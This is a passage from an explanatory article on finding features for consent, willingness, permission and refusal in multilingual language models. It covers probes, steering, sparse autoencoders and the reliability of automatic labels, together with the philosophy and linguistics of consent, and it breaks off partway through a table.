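# Features for Consent, Willingness and Refusal in Multilingual Language Models

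## How features inside a language model are found

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A multilingual model does this in many languages with a single set of learned numbers, called weights. As it runs, it turns text into long lists of other numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability search these lists for features, which are patterns that respond to one property of the text, such as a mention of a certain bridge or a verb in the past tense. A consent feature would respond to descriptions of a person voluntarily agreeing to something, a willingness feature to someone wanting something, and a refusal feature to someone turning it down. If such features worked across languages, they might help detect harassment or coerced agreement in languages that have few moderation tools. Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates a consent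 feature across languages, but there is much related work, and nearly all of it uses the same few methods.

### From text to activations

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list by adding numbers computed from that list and the lists of earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each activation is 4,096 numbers long. Because later tokens' lists are updated using earlier ones, the activation at the last token can carry information about the whole sentence, and many researchers use that activation.

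The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler et al., 2025) cites the example of a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most work therefore starts from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes this hypothesis and adds that a model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

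### A property as a direction

A direction is a vector in activation space. It fixes how much each number in the activation counts and with which sign. The simplest way to get one is to collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

This is the difference in means. Projecting a new activation $h$ onto it gives a score:

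$$s(h) = \frac{d \cdot h}{\|d\|}$$

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and $\|d\|$ is the length of $d$.

As an invented example, suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and each text was a guest's answer to an invitation. Two guests decline, and their texts have activations (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). Two accept, with (0, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The averages are (3, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 1), so the direction is their difference, (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Both declining texts score 5 and both accepting texts score 2. A fifth guest politely says he would rather stay at home. His text has activation (2, 4, 2) and scores (4 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4, which is closer to the refusals.

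The subtraction captures whatever differed between the two piles of text, which need not be declining. If the guests who declined also wrote more politely, part of the direction is politeness. (The refusal direction, which researchers link to a chatbot itself declining a request, is a difference in means too, and the same caution applies to it.)

### From scores to decisions

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and flags every text at or above it. Suppose five texts in which somebody declines score 10, 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five other texts score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The true-positive rate is the share of declining texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other texts that it flags.

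| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 of 5 (0.4) | 0 of 5 (0.0) |
| 6 | 4 of 5 (0.8) | 1 of 5 (0.2) |
| 3 | 5 of 5 (1.0) | 3 of 5 (0.6) |

AUROC is the area under the curve that these pairs of rates trace out, so it doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Here, the declining text scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs of one positive and one negative, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

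A detector with a good AUROC can still work poorly in practice for two reasons. First, positives may be rare. If 100 messages in 10,000 are positive, a detector with the middle row's rates flags 80 of them along with 1,980 harmless ones. Second, and more important for work across languages, a threshold chosen in one language may not suit another. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if the same ten texts in translation all scored 4 points higher, it would stay at 0.80, but the same threshold of 6 would flag all five positives and four of the five negatives.

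### Why a good reading is not proof of use

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The difference in means uses only the average activation of each group. A probe can also account for how widely the activations vary within each group and give less weight to the noisy parts, which makes it better at predicting the label. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed a range of directions between the two methods for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. The best probing directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means.

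But an activation may contain information that the model never uses. In the invented example, the second number alone separates the four original texts (3 for declining, 2 for accepting). A probe could rely only on that number even if the later layers did not use it.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give an example from Llama-2-7B. They fitted a probe on 8,000 prompts to predict the birth years of named people. They then took the model's activation for one person, born in the 1920s for example, and replaced only the part along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s. The squared error between the decade the model then predicted and the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. They fitted a second probe with a penalty on large weights and chose it for its effect on the output. It fitted the birth years less closely,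 but making the same replacement along its direction cut the error to 7.1.

The mathematics is short. Along any one principal direction of the data (one of the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary), the weight that the probe assigns is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the activations along that direction, $\lambda$ the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction along which activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny accidental covariance. Checking the probe on new data catches some of this: the error of the unpenalised birth-year probe rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people it had not seen. It does not catch all of it, since in a small test model Emneby and colleagues found a probe that predicted well on new data and still had virtually no effect on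 the output. Their theory covers numerical targets such as years, and most probes in practice are yes-or-no classifiers, so how often those fail in this way remains open.

### Steering as the causal test

Steering changes the activation while the model runs and watches the output:

$$h' = h + a\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the push. In the example, $a = 3$ turns the average accepting activation, (1, 2, 1), into the average declining activation, (3, 3, 3). If the model then continued a story of acceptance as though the guest had declined, that would be evidence that the direction affects what the model writes.

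A hard enough push in any direction disturbs the output, so Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each push changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences and compared directions only where this side effect was equal. For truthfulness, the best probing direction moved the answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did, but for sentiment it did about as well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had already reported that difference-in-means directions had more influence on a model's output than the directions of trained classifiers. The direction to use for detection may well differ from the one to use for a causal claim, so a study needs to test both.

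Random directions make a useful control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know", abstentions on questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random push with the same side effect. Even a clear result like this leaves some doubt, because steering can produce activations that never occur naturally and so engage parts of the network that would otherwise go unused. Swapping in a value from a real text, as in the birth-year test, reduces that risk.

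### Sparse autoencoders

All of this requires somebody to name the property first and gather texts for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a few active units out of many. An encoder computes the strength of every unit, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

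ReLU sets negative values to zero. $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and offsets, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one unit. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, which forces most units to zero. Other versions enforce sparsity directly. For example, the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) keep only the 32 strongest of about 131,000 units at each layer.

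The method could split the polite guest's activation, (2, 4, 2), into a "declining" unit with strength 3 along (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and a "politeness" unit with strength 3 along (0, 1, 0), which contribute (2, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 0). His projection score was 4 rather than 3 because the two directions overlap, so politeness added 1 to the score. Separating such mixtures is the method's main attraction.

The dictionary of units is incomplete, though. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million units, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found units for only about 60% of them, and rarer concepts were less likely to have one. A model can have a concept without a dedicated unit in the SAE, since several broader units together can identify it. A search for a consent unit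 could therefore miss a concept the model has, especially in a language that makes up little of the SAE's training text.

### Labels that can be wrong

SAE units are numbered but not named. Because there are tens of thousands to millions of them, researchers give the texts that activate a unit to another language model, which writes a description called an automatic label. A further model then commonly tests the label by using it to predict which texts activate the unit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DECODE* that models both write and test the labels, with no ground truth to check against. They distinguish labels that miss a surface pattern or a context from units that have no coherent pattern to describe. For example, the label "agreement" misses a surface pattern if the unit responds only to the word "yes".

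Tests of these labels justify some suspicion of them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked labels that GPT-4 had written for single neurons of an older model, and found that even the most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. For the units that Andrylie and colleagues examined, guesses from the labels were right about 75% of the time, against 50% for chance, and found only 64% of the cases where the unit was active. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which a model writes new texts from the label and the researchers check whether the unit responds. The default labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such units, scored between 16% and 38%, depending on the model and layer. One label described web development and coding instructions, but a text about HTML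 written from it produced zero activation, and the researchers found that the unit responded to the programming language Dart.

A unit with a correct label can still fail to respond to texts that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a model write texts similar to those that activated each unit. Of 1,347 units with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated the texts that failed to activate a unit as almost as close a match as genuine examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that some units, mostly ones that are rarely active, stop responding to a text when it is paraphrased. Translation changes a text much more than paraphrasing does, so units may also fail to respond to translated texts.

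### What makes a model multilingual

Multilingual models train on text in several languages, usually in unequal shares. Brinkmann and colleagues note that many of the best ones learned from text that was over 90% English. The tokenizer's vocabulary reflects this imbalance because it is built from frequent strings of characters. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) ran the same content in 111 languages through the tokenizer of Qwen3, an open model. Odia, a language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English. Hindi needed over four times as many, despite having plenty of digital text, and a language's script predicted how finely its text was split better than the amount of text did. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) gives the example of one Arabic word, meaning "and they will recognize it", that GPT-2's tokenizer cuts into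 eleven pieces, though newer tokenizers do better. Balanced data does not remove the gap. With a tokenizer trained on equal shares of each language, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) counted 1.97 tokens per Arabic word against 1.53 for English, and 89% of the Arabic tokens were fragments without meaning, against 58% of the English ones. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training hurts more when the language also has a small share of the model's own data, although the study could not separate that effect from the effect of the script.

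Splitting words into tokens affects where in the model a feature can be read. Mehta and colleagues found that models reassemble split words over successive layers. For example, "Layla" enters as "L", "ay" and "la"; "Lay" can be recovered after the first layer, but the full name only at the fifth, on the last token. A researcher who reads one fixed layer may therefore find an English verb of refusal fully assembled and its Odia counterpart only partly assembled. A low score for the Odia verb could then reflect the tokenizer as much as the concept.

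## Consent, willingness, permission and refusal told apart

Anyone who wants to find a consent feature must first sort texts into those that show consent and those that do not. If the people in the consenting texts are also eager, a difference in means will mix consent with eagerness, just as it mixed declining with politeness in the example of the guests. The sorting therefore needs definitions that distinguish consent from eagerness.

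Consent is voluntary agreement that makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example that taking someone's mug wrongs the owner, but borrowing it with the owner's consent does not. Willingness is a person's readiness or wish to do something, whether or not they have agreed to it. Permission is what a person, rule or authority allows. Coercion is pressure or threat that makes an apparent agreement involuntary. Refusal here means a person in the text declining something, not a chatbot declining a user's request.

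Permission and consent overlap but differ. A hospital's rules may allow students to watch an operation even though the patient never agreed to be watched. Permission also covers only certain people and certain acts. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman lets a visitor into her home, but this does not permit a second visitor to enter or the first to kiss her. A text can therefore describe both a real act of consent and something that nobody consented to.

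### Where wanting and agreeing come apart

People often agree to things they do not want. In Bolinger's example, a host lets someone he dislikes come to his party. Similarly, a patient may dread an operation but sign the consent form. People also turn down things they want, as when a driver who would love a second glass of wine declines it.

Peterson and Muehlenhard studied the same gap in sexual experiences in 2007. They defined wanting as desiring something, feeling inclined towards it or seeing it as positive, and consenting as being willing or agreeing. Their definition of consent therefore includes willingness, which the definition above keeps separate from agreement. They asked 77 college women about an experience of rape and 87 about consensual intercourse. Artime and Peterson (2015) report that 19% of the first group, about 15 women, had felt some wish for sex beforehand although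 they did not agree to it, and that 50% of the second group rated the sex as unwanted to some degree. The samples were small and all the women were students, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But a detector that treated signs of desire as consent would have been wrong about those 15 women, and one that treated reluctance as lack of consent would have been wrong about roughly half of the second group.

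"Wanting" can mean several things. *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd, 2005) reviews a book by the legal scholar Peter Westen, who counts three states of mind as a subjective choice: an unconditional desire, a preference given the circumstances, and an indifference so complete that the person leaves the matter to others. A patient who dreads surgery but chooses it has the second without the first. An annotator who asks only "did she want it?" will get different answers depending on which state people have in mind.

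### Agreement that does not count

Suppose an employee tells her manager, "Yes, I'll stay late." If he asked as a favour, she has probably consented. If he has just threatened to dismiss her, her agreement isn't voluntary, even though her words are the same. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, lists coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage among the things that stop consent from binding. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, asks more generally how informed, free and competent the person must be.

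Scholars disagree about what to call a "yes" given under threat. Westen says that a person who gives in to a threat has consented as a matter of fact, though not in law, because she chose the lesser evil. He wants to distinguish her from someone whom an attacker overpowers. Hurd replies that this distinction makes no moral difference, and that "coerced consent is no consent at all". She argues that the word should be kept for choices that change what another person may rightly do, and giving in to a threat gives the threatener no right to anything. The definition of consent above follows Hurd. Westen's distinction is still useful for sorting texts, because a threatened "yes" and a free "yes" share the same wording, and a feature that responds equally to both tracks agreement rather than consent.

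The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, sets a legal test for consent to sexual acts. Under Article 36, as quoted in Lewik's *Consent*, an entry in an online legal dictionary, consent must come voluntarily from the person's free will, "assessed in the context of the surrounding circumstances". A court must therefore consider the circumstances in which a person agreed as well as the words they used. A detector needs the same context, because it will miss a threat made three messages before the "yes" if it reads only the last message.

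Agreement can also fail because the person misunderstood. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 American case, a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm. As Hurd tells it, she did not realise she was about to get an injection, so she never chose one. Hurd concludes that the doctor violated her rights but was not to blame, since he had every reason to think she agreed.

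The person giving permission must also have the authority to give it. A man who tells a friend to take his housemate's bicycle may speak freely and sincerely, but the bicycle isn't his to lend. Similarly, a relative lacks the authority to agree to an operation for an adult patient who can decide for herself. Some agreements also fail because of their content. Simmons notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to commit a crime or to become a slave, however freely someone made it.

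### A state of mind or an act of communication

Silence is harder to classify because people disagree about what consent is. Some hold that consent is a state of mind, and that words or gestures are only evidence of it. Others hold that there is no consent until the person has expressed it.

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, defends the first view, that consent is a mental state. She starts from the odd fact that people can change one another's rights simply by deciding to. In a later review, she argues that consent can turn a wrong into a right because it is an exercise of the person's autonomy, and that since an autonomous choice is a mental state, consent must be one too. Hurd takes this state to be an intention that the other person perform the act, while Larry Alexander, who also defends the view, takes it to be a decision that one has no moral complaint. Neither thinks this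 mental state is sufficient when the person is under duress or unable to choose responsibly.

Communication still matters on this view. According to *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), its defenders hold that communication informs the other person of a permission that already exists. If a woman has privately decided that her neighbour may borrow her mug, he does not wrong her by taking it without asking. He is still to blame if he had no good reason to think she agreed.

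Tom Dougherty argued for the second view in 2015, mainly by comparing consent with promising. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016) sets out his argument in steps. A promise creates a duty and consent removes one, so each is the reverse of the other. Nobody can make a promise silently. Suppose that Paula lets Tim use her car while she is away, and he promises to water her plants in return. It would be strange if his promise required words but her consent could happen in her head.

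The comparison rests on the claim that promises and consent exist to let people rely on each other. For that, both sides must know what has changed and know that the other knows it. Communication is the most dependable way to produce this common knowledge. The blog's author points out that custom can sometimes produce it too, so the argument shows that communication is nearly always needed in practice, but not that consent is impossible without it.

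In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) accept that promises require communication but deny that consent does. One of their arguments compares the blame due to two men. Sid has sex with Sara; both are shy adults, both privately intend it, and neither says anything. Tony has sex with Teresa, knowing that she is unwilling. Neither woman has communicated consent, and both men know this. They argue that if consent required communication, the law would have to hold Sid as culpable as Tony, which seems badly wrong.

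*Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) presents Sid and Sara's case as a strengthened version of the objection, and answers it by separating whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. Sid and Tony both acted impermissibly, but Tony did something far worse because he also acted against Teresa's will. The law could reflect this by defining two offences, one for acting without the person's inner willingness and a lesser one for acting without any expression of it. Dougherty accepts that the absence of communication alone could then no longer mark out the most serious sexual offences. He also notes a problem for campaigns that teach both that consent means a clear, expressed "yes" and that sex without consent is rape. Together, these claims imply that Sid is a rapist, unless "consent" changes its meaning between them.

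The other side also argues from abandoned property. Alexander imagines Jane, who leaves her lawn mower in the driveway and decides never to claim it again. On his view, her decision makes the mower ownerless, and if a private decision can give up ownership, it can also give consent. Dougherty responds with the case of Harriet, who leaves her scarf at a party, decides it isn't worth collecting, then changes her mind and messages the host to arrange a time. Surely the scarf is still hers, but she would have no claim to it if her first decision had been enough to abandon it. He adds that property rules may be partly conventional, and so a poor guide to rights over one's own body.

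Bolinger goes further than Dougherty by holding that communicating consent is ordinarily sufficient, even if the person did not inwardly mean it. Her argument uses an imaginary world in which a person's real desires alone decide what others may do to them. Arnold asks Beth, a surgeon, for an operation that would probably improve his life. He seems sincere, but people misjudge their own desires, and if he is mistaken, Beth will seriously wrong him by operating. She might therefore reasonably decline. Consent solves this problem by moving the risk from Beth to Arnold, but only if Beth can tell whether he has given it. Because this view lets people bind themselves by what they seem to say, Bolinger also wants strict limits on which behaviour counts as communicating consent.

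The matter remains unsettled. Dougherty himself observes that philosophers report opposite intuitions about the same cases, and *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022) starts from the point, accepted on all sides, that the everyday word has several senses. A feature study doesn't have to resolve this dispute. It can give each text one label for what the person inwardly chose and another for what they expressed, and then check which label a feature correlates with. In a novel, the narrator may report that a character has silently made up her mind, but a chat log holds only what people wrote to each other, so a moderation tool for chats has no direct access to the state that Hurd calls consent.

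For Hurd, whether silence is consent depends on what the silent person was thinking, whereas Dougherty regards a mere failure to protest as too ambiguous to be consent.

### Refusing without saying no

People seldom refuse with a bare "no". In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) describe refusals as complex pieces of conversation with delays (a pause or an "um"), prefaces ("well"), palliatives (softening remarks such as "that's really kind of you") and accounts (reasons, such as an early start tomorrow). They object to training that tells women to "just say no", because a woman should not have to say "no" to be understood as refusing sex. Their evidence was young women's descriptions of how refusals work, so they could only argue that young men understand refusals in the same way. Young men in two later focus groups did show that understanding.

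Linguists code refusals with a scheme that Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz published in 1990. CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, illustrates this kind of coding with a boss who asks an employee to stay until about nine in the evening. The reply has five parts:

| Part of the reply | Code |
|---|---|
| She would really like to | Willingness |
| But she can't | Direct refusal |
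| She is sorry | Apology |
| She has plans | Reason |
| She really can't stay | Direct refusal |

The reply never uses the word "no", though two of its parts count as direct refusals. A detector for negative words would catch them through "can't". But the employee could leave out both parts and say only that she would like to, is sorry and has plans, and her boss would still understand that she was refusing. She first expresses willingness, so a willingness feature could respond correctly to those words while the reply as a whole is a refusal. A detector that judged agreement by the highest willingness score anywhere in the message would classify this refusal as agreement.

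Chen and Yang (2007) found that learners of English and native speakers of American English both preferred indirect refusals. The study gave 12 scripted dialogues to 40 people in each group and asked them to write the reply. Written replies leave out pauses and tone of voice, so the study probably understates how much of a refusal people convey without words. The title of Clausen (2020), *"Next Time" Means "No"*, gives an especially hard example. Someone who answers a sexual advance with "next time" has declined, but uses no negative word and even seems to look forward to another occasion.

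A detector that looks for the word "no" would also flag refusals where there are none. "No, not at all" in answer to "Do you mind if I borrow your pen?" grants permission. In some cultures, a polite guest turns down food twice and accepts the third offer. That convention doesn't apply to sexual advances, so a detector would need to consider what the person is refusing as well as how they refuse.

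### How languages express wanting and permission

The employee's "I can't" literally means that she is unable to stay, but in English it could equally mean that someone has forbidden her to, and here she uses it to refuse. Other languages express these meanings differently, so a translated test sentence may not activate the same feature.

Haspelmath's chapter *'Want' Complement Subjects*, in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, covers 283 languages. In 230 of them, "want" is a separate word, usually a verb, that combines with a phrase for what the person wants to do. In 45 it is an affix attached to the main verb, and in 8 it is a particle, a small word that never changes its form. Haspelmath put any language with such an affix or particle in the last two groups even if it also has a separate verb for "want", so fewer than 53 languages may lack the verb altogether.

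*Situational Possibility*, by van der Auwera and Ammann, covers 234 languages and treats ability and permission as two uses of one category. Of these languages, 63 can express the category with an affix on the verb, 158 cannot but use a verbal construction such as English "may", and 13 use only other means, such as particles, nouns or adverbs. Because the figures combine ability and permission, they do not show how many languages keep the two apart.

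The examples below, all from these two chapters, come from seven language families. Hyphens separate the pieces of a word.

| Language (family) | Sentence | Piece by piece | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish (Turkic) | *Ankara-ya git-mek ist-iyor-um* | Ankara-to go-(infinitive) want-(ongoing)-I | I want to go to Ankara |
| Apurinã (Arawakan) | *nhi-nhika-ene-ta-ru* | I-eat-want-(verb marker)-it | I wanted to eat it |
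| Itzaj (Mayan) | *Tak u-wen-el* | want he/she-sleep-(incomplete) | He or she wants to sleep |
| Lavukaleve (East Papuan) | *Ngai a-vo-nen?* | I I-come-can | Can I come? |
| Daga (Dagan) | *War-ait* | get-we.will | We will get it, or we can get it |
| Slovene (Indo-European) | *Lahkó me poklíčete, kàdar kóli želíte* | easily me you.call when ever you.wish | You may call me whenever you wish |
| Korean (Koreanic) | *Ne-nun ka-to coh-ta* | you-(topic) go-even.if good-(statement) | You may go |

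In Turkish, a researcher can find the verb for wanting and read the model's activation there. In Apurinã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, wanting is expressed by a short affix in the middle of a longer word, and a tokenizer may split that word so that no token corresponds to "want". Daga has a verb form that covers both what will happen and what can happen, and readers can tell which is meant only from context. Slovene can express permission with a word that literally means "easily".

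Korean offers the clearest contrast with English. The Korean sentence in the table gives permission by stating that it is good even if you go. To say that a grandfather can drive, Korean uses a noun meaning "way", so the sentence is roughly "a way for him to drive exists". Two English sentences with "can", one about permission and one about ability, may therefore have Korean translations that share no modal word. French *pouvoir* is broader and covers ability, permission and likelihood. If a supposed permission feature responds to *pouvoir* and "can" but not to the Korean permission sentence, it may be tracking a type of verb. A researcher could check whether the feature also responds to English sentences about ability, which use "can" without expressing permission.

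Words for wanting have similar complications. In Maricopa, a language of Arizona, the verb in "Do you want to be a doctor?" also means "think", and an ending on the other verb expresses some or all of the wish. Haspelmath's counts cover only sentences like "I want to go", in which the same person wants and acts. Consent typically concerns what someone else does, as in "I want you to go", and Haspelmath shows in a separate paper that languages often build these two kinds of sentence differently. The obvious test sentences, about the speaker's own plans, would therefore miss the construction that matters most for consent.

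### Eight cases

The table below compares these distinctions. "Wanted" and "agreed" concern the person whose answer is at issue, and "agreed" means that they expressed agreement in words or conduct. "Voluntary" applies only where there is an agreement. "Permitted" means that the other person may go ahead. In the ladder case, the owner's private decision is enough for consent on Hurd's view but not on Dougherty's. Hurd would need to know the silent man's thoughts to say whether he consented, while Dougherty would say that he did not.

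| Case | Wanted | Agreed | Voluntary | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman gladly lends a friend her mug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A host lets a guest he dislikes come to his party | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A woman is attracted to a colleague but turns down a kiss | Yes | No | – | No |
| A clerk lends his manager money after she threatens to dismiss him | No | Yes | No | No |
| A man happily lends out his housemate's bicycle without asking her | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
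| A woman would like her neighbour to use her ladder and decides that he may, but never tells him | Yes | No | – | Disputed |
| A man stays silent when his date asks to spend the night, and nobody knows his thoughts | Unknown | No | – | Disputed |
| A nurse gladly agrees to a shift longer than the law allows | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

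## Candidate features for wanting, permission and coercion, and how to test them

A researcher can look for these features without training an SAE. Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of SAE units, lets visitors search more than 50 million units and directions from open models. They can search the automatic labels by meaning, or enter a sentence and see which units respond to it. Searches for wanting, permission, consent and coercion all return units with matching labels, but each label is only a guess about what the unit does.

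### What the catalogue contains

Each unit's page shows its labels, its activation density (the share of tokens on which the unit is active), and the tokens that the unit's direction raises most in the model's next-token predictions. The labels mostly describe the texts that activate the unit, while the token list shows what the unit makes the model more likely to write, so comparing the two is a quick check. The table shows ten units with shortened labels.

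| Model | Automatic label | Among the tokens raised most | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Desire or willingness for something | wanting, needing, wishing, hating | 0.011% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11 | Want | reluctance, unwilling, Carly | 0.015% |
| GPT-2 Small, attention | Coercion and manipulation | compromise, concessions, obey | 0.289% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Consent and consensual topics | consenting, consent, voluntary, willingly | 0.048% |
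| Gemma 2B | Consent and consensual interactions | CONS, Consensus, Consent | 0.138% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Terms related to consent | consent, opt, informed | 0.029% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 26 | Permission and consent | permission, consent, approval | 0.139% |
| GPT-2 Small | Permission mentioned or required | permission, consent, blessing | 0.015% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | Authorization and permissions | permission, permiso | 0.058% |
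| Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 | The word "consent" | a slash, the letter A, three dots | 1.562% |

The first unit looks like a good candidate for a willingness feature, but it may have as much to do with one grammatical form of attitude verbs as with desire. The ten tokens on its Neuronpedia page all end in "-ing", and they include "hating" and "lacking" as well as "wanting" and "longing".

Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the Llama 3.1 unit for "want" with just that word, and o4-mini wrote that it responds to expressions of desire, meaning forms of "want". The list of tokens the unit raises is little help, because it includes "reluctance" and "unwilling" alongside "Carly" and "Fairy", all with nearly the same tiny weight.

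The coercion unit comes from an SAE trained on attention outputs, which carry information from earlier tokens. GPT-4o mini wrote its label. The unit raises the logits for "obey" and "obedience", but also for "compromise" and "concessions", which are just as common in ordinary bargaining. The Neuronpedia page doesn't show whether the unit responds differently to a threat than to a negotiation between two firms.

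Of the units with a consent label, the one in Gemma 2 27B is the clearest. It raises the probability of "voluntary" and "willingly", which an ordinary word detector would be less likely to do. However, according to its second label, it detects the root "consens", in both "consensual" and "non-consensual". If that label is right, the unit responds to the topic of consent whether or not anybody consented. Another Neuronpedia unit has the same problem, since its label covers both willingness and unwillingness, and the token it raises most is "to".

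Several of the other units seem to follow spelling or a narrow context. The Gemma 2B unit raises "CONS" and "Consensus" more than "Consent". The Llama unit that raises "opt" and "informed" fits privacy notices and medical forms. A GPT-2 Small unit labelled as the word "consent" raises "decree" most, probably because a consent decree is a type of court order. The last unit in the table is active on about one token in 64, far more often than the word "consent" appears in text, so its label can't fully describe it.

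Labels for the same unit can also disagree. For one unit in Llama 3.1 8B, one model's label was only "to", while another's was polite ways of declining, such as "do not wish to". If the second label is correct, the unit would be a feature for described refusal. Neuronpedia also has a GPT-2 Small unit labelled as reluctance or unwillingness. The label closest to absent consent is on another Neuronpedia page and concerns scenes of sexual violence, which would cover only the most extreme cases.

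No published study appears to have isolated and tested a consent or permission feature, even in English alone. The closest work is *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, a 2026 study of privacy norms. It compares activations for appropriate and inappropriate flows of information, and uses the main axis of variation in the differences as a "privacy direction". This method is a useful template, but information can flow appropriately without consent. For example, a doctor may properly send a patient's notes to a specialist even though the patient never agreed to that particular transfer.

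### Why a good label is weak evidence

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has described how it prompts a model to write such labels. The model picks out a few striking tokens, looks for patterns, lists the tokens the unit makes more likely, and then writes a description. Because the procedure starts from striking tokens, the label may well describe just a word.

The usual check, predicting a unit's activations from its label, can fail to show that the unit responds only to a particular word. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model uses the label to sort 50 documents into bins by predicted activation, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins. Most ordinary documents about consent contain the word "consent", so a unit that responds only to that word could score well under the label "people agreeing to things".

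In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) show that a feature's label can be very inaccurate. They tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues in Llama 3.1 8B, using a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. Two of the units in the table, at layers 22 and 26, also come from Llama Scope.

The basic results held up. A unit labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the closer a sentence was to the subject of coffee. Units for more abstract subjects also responded to those subjects, including one for regret, mourning and sadness.

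Other units did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". One labelled for Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". A unit labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded just as readily to text about a photographer setting the exposure of a picture. A unit labelled as mentions of climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens.

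The labels were also poor at distinguishing similar units. Five units in one layer had labels about coffee, with different emphases such as café culture or drinks including wine. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how all five units responded. The unit whose label the terms were meant to fit responded most strongly for only two of the five sets. The unit for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone.

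These examples are hand-picked, and Ronge and colleagues do not claim they are representative, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them. But coffee is an easy concept, because few words refer to it and people rarely disagree about what counts. A researcher who finds several units labelled "consent" has less reason than with coffee to rely on the labels to tell them apart.

### Vary wanting and agreement separately

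A proper test starts with texts that vary wanting and agreeing independently. Each situation, such as a request to borrow a mug, needs four versions: the owner wants to lend it and agrees, wants to but declines, would rather not but agrees, or would rather not and declines. Everything else should stay as similar as possible, including length, politeness and the people involved.

Suppose that a unit has the following average activations. The numbers are invented.

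| | Agreed | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|
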